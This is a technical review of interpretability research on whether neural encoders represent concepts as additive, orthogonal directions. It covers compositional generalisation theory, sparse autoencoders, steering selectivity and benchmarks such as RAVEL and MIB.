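The theorem covers k yes-or-no concepts with linear readouts, fitted by gradient descent on the logistic loss. In one version, an allowed training set is any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. In the other, it is any one combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. If all three requirements hold, the embedding of every combination is a sum of one vector per concept, and the effect directions of different concepts are orthogonal.

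The proof uses the smaller training sets:

1. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin.
2. In a set built around one combination, only one member has the opposite value of concept i. That member must lie exactly on the edge of the margin.
3. Stability means that the readout stays the same when the set has a different centre. Since any combination can be the lone member of some set, all combinations lie on the edge of the margin. The score for concept i therefore has only two possible values and doesn't depend on the other concepts.
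4. The weights with the widest margin point along the shortest line between the two classes. Together with step 3, this implies that the line joins two combinations that differ only in concept i. Changing concept i therefore always moves the embedding by the same vector, which is parallel to the readout.
5. Changing concept j doesn't affect the score for concept i, so the effect direction of j is perpendicular to the readout for i and hence to the effect direction of i.

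The converse also holds. If the effects add and are orthogonal, any allowed training set gives correct and stable readouts.

The room embedding shows what can go wrong when effect directions overlap. Let wall colour be 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let size be 0 for small and 1 for large. The four combinations have the embeddings

(0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8).

With two concepts, any three combinations form an allowed training set. If the blue wall with the large object is missing, the widest-margin readout for wall colour is proportional to (1, −0.75). This is the perfect readout w₁, and it classifies the missing combination correctly. If the green wall with the large object is missing, the readout is proportional to (1, 0), and its boundary lies where the first entry is 0.5. The missing combination has a first entry of 0.6, so the readout misclassifies its green wall as blue.

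However, if the cosine between the effect directions in this example is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the readouts classify every combination correctly, whichever one is left out of the fit. Only stability fails, because the readout for wall colour is proportional to (1, −0.31) for some training sets and (1, 0) for others. So the readouts can be correct on new combinations even if the effects aren't orthogonal, but the theorem requires the much stronger condition that retraining leaves every probability unchanged.

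Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation but defend it, arguing that without it, boundaries could pass arbitrarily close to the data and shift with every new training set. They also construct embeddings in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly, even though sums of concept vectors explain as little as 32% of the variance.

The result also depends on the training method. In an additive embedding, any three of the four room combinations are enough to find both effect directions by subtraction, and the inverse matrix then gives perfect readouts despite the overlap. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such readouts are possible in principle, but consider only standard training practically interesting. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and one embedding per combination, so it ignores other variation between images.

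### How close trained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing encoders meet these conditions. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP families and the DINO family, which learns from images without captions. The test images came from the reduced versions of PUG: Animals, dSprites and MPI3D, which contain every combination once.

They restricted the embeddings to the directions used by probes for the listed concepts, then whitened them. Next, they estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging all embeddings with that value, and computed R², the share of the variance explained by sums of these vectors. Whitening prevents one strong concept from hiding a failure in another. In a constructed example where the embedding contained nothing about the second concept, R² was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

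For trained encoders, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a CLIP-type encoder with random weights. The ranges overlap because they cover three datasets, but the trained encoders scored higher on each one. The average absolute cosine between the effects of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 for the trained encoders and 0.32 for the random encoder. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.03, so the concept effects in trained encoders still overlap somewhat. Co-occurrence can't explain this overlap, because the grids are complete.

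Probes were fitted on 10% of the combinations and tested on a different 10%. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations, and the random encoder was worst on both measures. The pattern also appeared with other amounts of training data and when text embeddings replaced the fitted probes. On dSprites and MPI3D, the relationship between R² and accuracy flattened once accuracy was close to its maximum.

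This correlation fits the theorem but is not a strong test of it. The theorem describes perfect, stable generalisation, and no encoder in the survey had an exactly additive embedding. Better encoders may also have less noise and more accurate probes, which would produce the same correlation even if additivity didn't help. Many of the encoders share designs or training data, so they aren't independent cases. A more direct test would fit readouts on many sets of combinations and check whether the encoders with the most stable readouts also have the most additive and orthogonal effects.

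### Different settings, different directions

The images within each of these grids look broadly alike. Sonthalia and colleagues used their shifts between paired images to test whether a direction also holds across very different kinds of images, or settings.

They measure how consistent the shifts are within a setting by taking the mean cosine between each shift and the average of all the others. For the shifts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three cosines are 0.45, 0.45 and 1, so the score is 0.63. Leaving each shift out of its own average is important because including it would raise the score for 30 unrelated shifts from about 0 to 0.18. To test a second setting, they compare its shifts with the average shift from the first.

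The score is higher than the typical cosine between two shifts, because averaging the shifts cancels much of their variation. With many pairs, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between two shifts.

The baseline was shifts between random pairs of images. The table gives the percentage of tests, across 46 encoders, in which the score was significantly above this baseline.

| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
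|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 |
| Bright to dark | 99.5 | 77.2 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for this pattern, in which an encoder has a consistent direction within each setting but no single direction for all of them. They suggest that scores are high for dogs and horses because a photograph and a sketch of a horse have the same shape, whereas a handwritten 3 and three fingers don't look much alike. The overall figure of 52.2% between settings is lower than the 67% average of the ten rows because concepts with more settings contribute more tests.

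Transfer also differed greatly between encoders. For the change from two to three, an encoder trained on labelled images showed no detectable transfer in eight of 12 ordered pairs of settings, while a CLIP encoder showed some in all 12. Even detectable transfer could be very weak, with CLIP scoring from 0.08 to 0.29 between settings, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Encoders with more consistent directions within settings generally had more consistent directions between them.

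The directions also worked as classifiers in new settings, and worked better in encoders with higher scores between settings. However, Sonthalia and colleagues set the classification threshold using five images per class from the new setting, so only the direction transferred. A direction for "three" fitted only on digits therefore needs testing on other kinds of picture before anyone uses it as a general direction for the number.

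### New combinations of many concepts

When an embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear readout can fail on new combinations even if every concept has a fixed effect direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study this case. Take again the three concepts in a two-number embedding, with effect directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

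Suppose the training data contain only two combinations of concepts, the first with the second and the second with the third. The readout (1, 0.58) is perpendicular to d₂, so it returns the exact amount of the first concept, z₁, when the first and second occur together. When the second and third occur together, it returns a negative number, which correctly indicates that the first is absent. But for a new combination of the first and third, it returns z₁ − z₃, which is 0 if both amounts are 0.8. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that uses this readout to test whether z₁ exceeds 0.5 is always right on the training combinations but only 62.5% accurate on the new one.

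A search for the sparsest code could still find the right answer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These figures omit unknown constants, so they indicate only the rough size of the gap.

Their main experiments used artificial embeddings with 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually ten of them active at a time. One target concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. A classifier used either the raw embedding or the codes each method produced to predict whether the target's amount exceeded 0.5.

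Searching for the code with the true dictionary gave about 0.97 accuracy on new combinations at every dictionary size, so the embeddings contained enough information. When the dictionary also had to be learned, DL-FISTA, a form of classical dictionary learning, reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. It fell behind the probe with larger dictionaries. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw embedding at any size.

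To find out why the SAEs failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE dictionaries but replaced the one-step encoder with a search. This helped little in the main comparison, where the MCC between recovered and true amounts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, scored 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the main problem is learning the dictionary. At 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right directions, with average cosines to the true ones of only 0.2 to 0.35.

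With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the SAEs improved little or got worse. The results for TopK SAEs at this size are hard to reconcile, since their MCC was about 0.4 in one experiment and 0.87 in another.

Too little data may also explain part of the failure with large dictionaries. The experiments that varied the number of concepts used 5,000 training examples, so with 10,000 concepts, each concept was active in only about five examples. ConSDL, a similar method, succeeded with 12,288 artificial directions, which suggests that large dictionaries are feasible in principle.

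As a remedy, Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose searching for each code and developing dictionary learning that works at scale. On text classification with the language model Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA codes had an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for the raw embedding and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The search is therefore practical with 16,384 dictionary directions, but it improves on a probe of the raw embedding by only 0.2 percentage points. The test used new texts rather than new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text leaves out known combinations.

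## Does moving along a direction change only its own concept?

A direction can predict a concept correctly in every held-out combination even if the network never uses it. If an embedding stores wall colour in two entries and the later layers use only the second, a probe on the first always predicts the colour correctly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention a real case in which a linear readout could detect the moral framing of a text, but the framing had no measurable effect on the language model's verdicts.

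A direction can also change concepts other than its own. For example, w₁ reads out wall colour perfectly, but adding it to the room embedding also shrinks the object. A researcher can find either problem only by changing the embedding and running the rest of the network.

### The intervention test

1. Fit a direction for each concept at one layer, and set aside fresh inputs for the test.
2. Run the network on a test input and record the output.
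3. Run it again up to the chosen layer and change the embedding. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. An interchange intervention instead replaces the part of the embedding along the direction with the same part from another input.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed embedding.
5. Measure how much the target concept and every other concept changed, either from the network's answer or with probes on a later layer.
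6. Repeat for every concept, and make a table with one row per direction moved and one column per concept measured.

If each direction isolates its concept, the only large entries in the table are on the diagonal, except where two values exclude each other. The experiments that inserted a necktie or removed a timestamp along orthogonalised CAVs were also interventions, but they did not test every direction against every concept.

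### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues filled in such a table for sentences from a grammar that labels each one with a voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, they more often sampled sentences that had both. This affected only how the directions were fitted, because the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen.

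They compared probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including the ReLU type (which sets negative values to zero), the Top-K type, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between the embeddings of two sentences. Probes had the highest MCC until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, when their scores dropped sharply. The SSAE's MCC stayed about the same even when the correlation was perfect.

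All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. This means that most atoms responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms. Probes limited to a small number of atoms usually improved little once that number passed about ten. Mueller and colleagues expected from these scores that steering one atom might fail to change its target concept but would rarely change anything else.

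To test this, they chose the atom that correlated most strongly with each concept value, such as "science" or "past", and set its amount to five times its highest value in the training data. They then decoded the result and added back the part of the embedding that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log odds of every concept value.

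Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the atom for value i. The two main scores are

selectivity = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ| and independence = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|,

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if an atom changes little besides its own concept, and independence is high if other concepts' atoms barely affect this one. Both scores exceed 1 when the intended effect is larger than all the unintended ones combined. The table gives averages, with the best single case in parentheses.

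| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
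| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually increased its target but had large side effects. The sums cover seven to nine other values, so an atom with a selectivity of 0.29 changes each of them, on average, 38% to 49% as much as its target. At a selectivity of 0.84, it changes them 13% to 17% as much. Both scores fall as a study measures more concepts, so they are not comparable between studies with different lists of concepts.

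Stronger correlation between concepts in the SAE's training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so it can't be the main cause of the side effects. When the correlation was complete, though, its effect was visible in some of the generated text. Steered towards science after the opening "Once upon a time", Gemma wrote about a girl with a heart condition. It also described her as "brave" when the SAE's training data had always paired science with positive sentiment.

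### Effects can add and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues next tested whether the side effects came from interactions between atoms. They steered two atoms at once and checked whether the joint effect equaled the sum of the separate effects, a property they call disjointness. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

In the room embedding, the effects of two edits add exactly, but each edit also changes the other concept. Adding the readout direction for wall colour raises wall colour by 1.56 and lowers size by 0.94, and adding the one for size raises size by 1.56 and lowers wall colour by 0.94. Adding both directions raises each concept by 0.62, the sum of the separate effects.

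The effects add whenever the network is roughly linear between the edit and the measurement. Even two copies of the same direction would then pass the test, so additivity doesn't show that two concepts occupy separate parts of the embedding. For the SSAE, additivity is automatic because the edit and the measuring probes are both on the final layer, with no nonlinear step between them. Additivity is still useful for controlling a model, because someone who knows each edit's side effects can predict what a combination will do and perhaps use one edit to cancel another's side effects.

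### Directions that detect and directions that control

The side effects may have occurred because Mueller and colleagues chose atoms by what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) had found that the atoms that detect a concept are rarely the ones that control it.

They gave each atom two scores, both based on the 20 words its direction would promote if the model converted it straight into output. The input score is the share of the atom's most activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly increased the atom's amount on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed words became.

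In two sizes of Gemma-2, atoms in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. An atom in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering it moderately did not bring up the concept, and steering it hard made the model repeat "school". Steering an atom in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

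Removing atoms with low output scores raised the average number of listed words in a short generated text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, because the output score also measures how strongly an atom promotes those words. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, also scores fluency and whether the model follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report SAE scores roughly three times the published AxBench scores, but their own rerun without filtering also scored higher than the published results. Filtering raised the rerun's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07.

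*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing atoms by their statistical association with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer that behaviour. Locating a variable and controlling it can also be competing aims within a single subspace. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a subspace to locate a variable, then added a training objective for controlling it. This lowered localisation accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and raised control success by 7.9.

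Choosing atoms that control a concept does not necessarily isolate that concept. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time using gradients to choose atoms by their estimated influence on a concept's probe. Steering had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

### Changing one fact about a city

The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the intervention test to facts a language model has learned. It covers five types of entity, each with at least four attributes. For example, its 3,552 cities each have a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

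To test a subspace for "continent", researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the embedding in that subspace with the corresponding part of the embedding from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

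On prompts the model answers correctly, a method that changed nothing would score 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso, giving a Disentangle score of 50. A score near 50 is therefore not evidence of separation. The table gives the original results for Llama2-7B.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole embedding | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
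| Subspace from adversarial probes | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned selection of single neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns a subspace by training interventions on it to produce the intended change in the model's answer. The multi-task version also trains them to leave other attributes unchanged, so its objective closely matches the benchmark's score. This gives it an advantage over PCA and SAEs, which use labels only to choose which directions to edit.

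Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. None of the five supervised methods in the study could separate those last two pairs. *HyperDAS* (2025), which later outperformed multi-task DAS on a newer Llama model, also learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. Isolation also depends on the layer. The Iso score for "country" rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

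*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes three of RAVEL's city attributes. Muratore and Mathis later added a random subspace as a baseline. The table gives accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Selected SAE atoms | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
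| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |
| Whole embedding | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

On average, SAE atoms did about as well as a random subspace. At their best layer they did 4 to 10 points better, but had no clear advantage over plain neurons. Random subspaces may score above 50 for continent because two cities are often on the same continent, so the "new" answer is already correct.

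The type of SAE also matters. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL to compare SAEs and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at different levels, did best. SAEs with more than 400 active atoms also scored higher, perhaps because a strict sparsity rule forces several concepts into one atom. But in *C²R* (2026), reducing splitting and absorption left the RAVEL score close to the baseline's.

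In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran RAVEL five times on one SAE. The Disentangle score varied by only 0.2%, but the Cause score was so noisy that differences below 0.075 between single runs mean little. RAVEL needs a real language model, so nobody can check it against known directions.

### What the test can get wrong

An edit can produce an embedding that no input would. Mueller and colleagues set atoms to five times their highest natural value, so some of the side effects they observed may come from the size of the edit. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which take replacement values from real inputs. But combining half of one embedding with half of another can still produce an embedding that no input would.

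A trained direction can also have a larger effect than the network ever produces. Suppose that switching from one input to another changes an embedding by (1, 1), and that the output changes by three times the change in the first entry minus twice the change in the second. Replacing the whole embedding raises the output by 3 − 2 = 1, but replacing only the first entry raises it by 3, because the change in the second entry no longer lowers it by 2.

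Tanyel and Ayvaz found this in real models. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as replacing the whole embedding. In a test with movie reviews, a DAS direction at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of replacing the whole embedding there. When they froze the attention weights, which control how information passes between words, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared. Much of the excess comes from a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. Training DAS to match the effect the network produces removed most of the excess. Reports of a large steering effect should therefore include the effect of replacing the whole embedding at the same place.

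With images, researchers can train for realism directly. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) train a generator to alter a picture along several "concepts" that change a classifier's decision, and test it on datasets including Shapes3D. One extra network penalises unrealistic pictures, and another is trained to identify which concept changed. As with DisCo, though, each change may still mix several factors even if a network can distinguish it from the others.

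The probe that measures the result can be entangled too. Mueller and colleagues checked that each of their final-layer probes was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, but an entangled probe can pass that check. Suppose wall colour z₁ is −1 for green and 1 for blue, size z₂ is −1 or 1, and a probe for wall colour computes z₁ + 0.3z₂. The sign of this score always matches z₁, so the probe is perfect for wall colour and at chance for size. But steering size to z₂ = 5 in a room with a green wall raises the score to −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which wrongly indicates a blue wall. RAVEL avoids such probes by checking the model's answer, but it misses any side effect too small to change that answer.

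Finally, some concepts depend on each other. The grammar makes sentiment and domain independent, but a language model trained on ordinary text may have learned that scientific writing is usually neutral. Steering towards science would then lower the odds of positive sentiment even if the science direction were correct. To estimate how much of this comes from the model, a researcher could rewrite sentences so that only the domain changes, then measure how much the sentiment probe's output changes without steering.

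In RAVEL, a city's country determines its continent. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but RAVEL counts that as an error. Reading out the continent at the edited layer and at later layers can help explain such a result. If the readout changes at the edited layer, the edited direction probably carries information about the continent. If it changes only in later layers, the network may have computed the continent from the new country.
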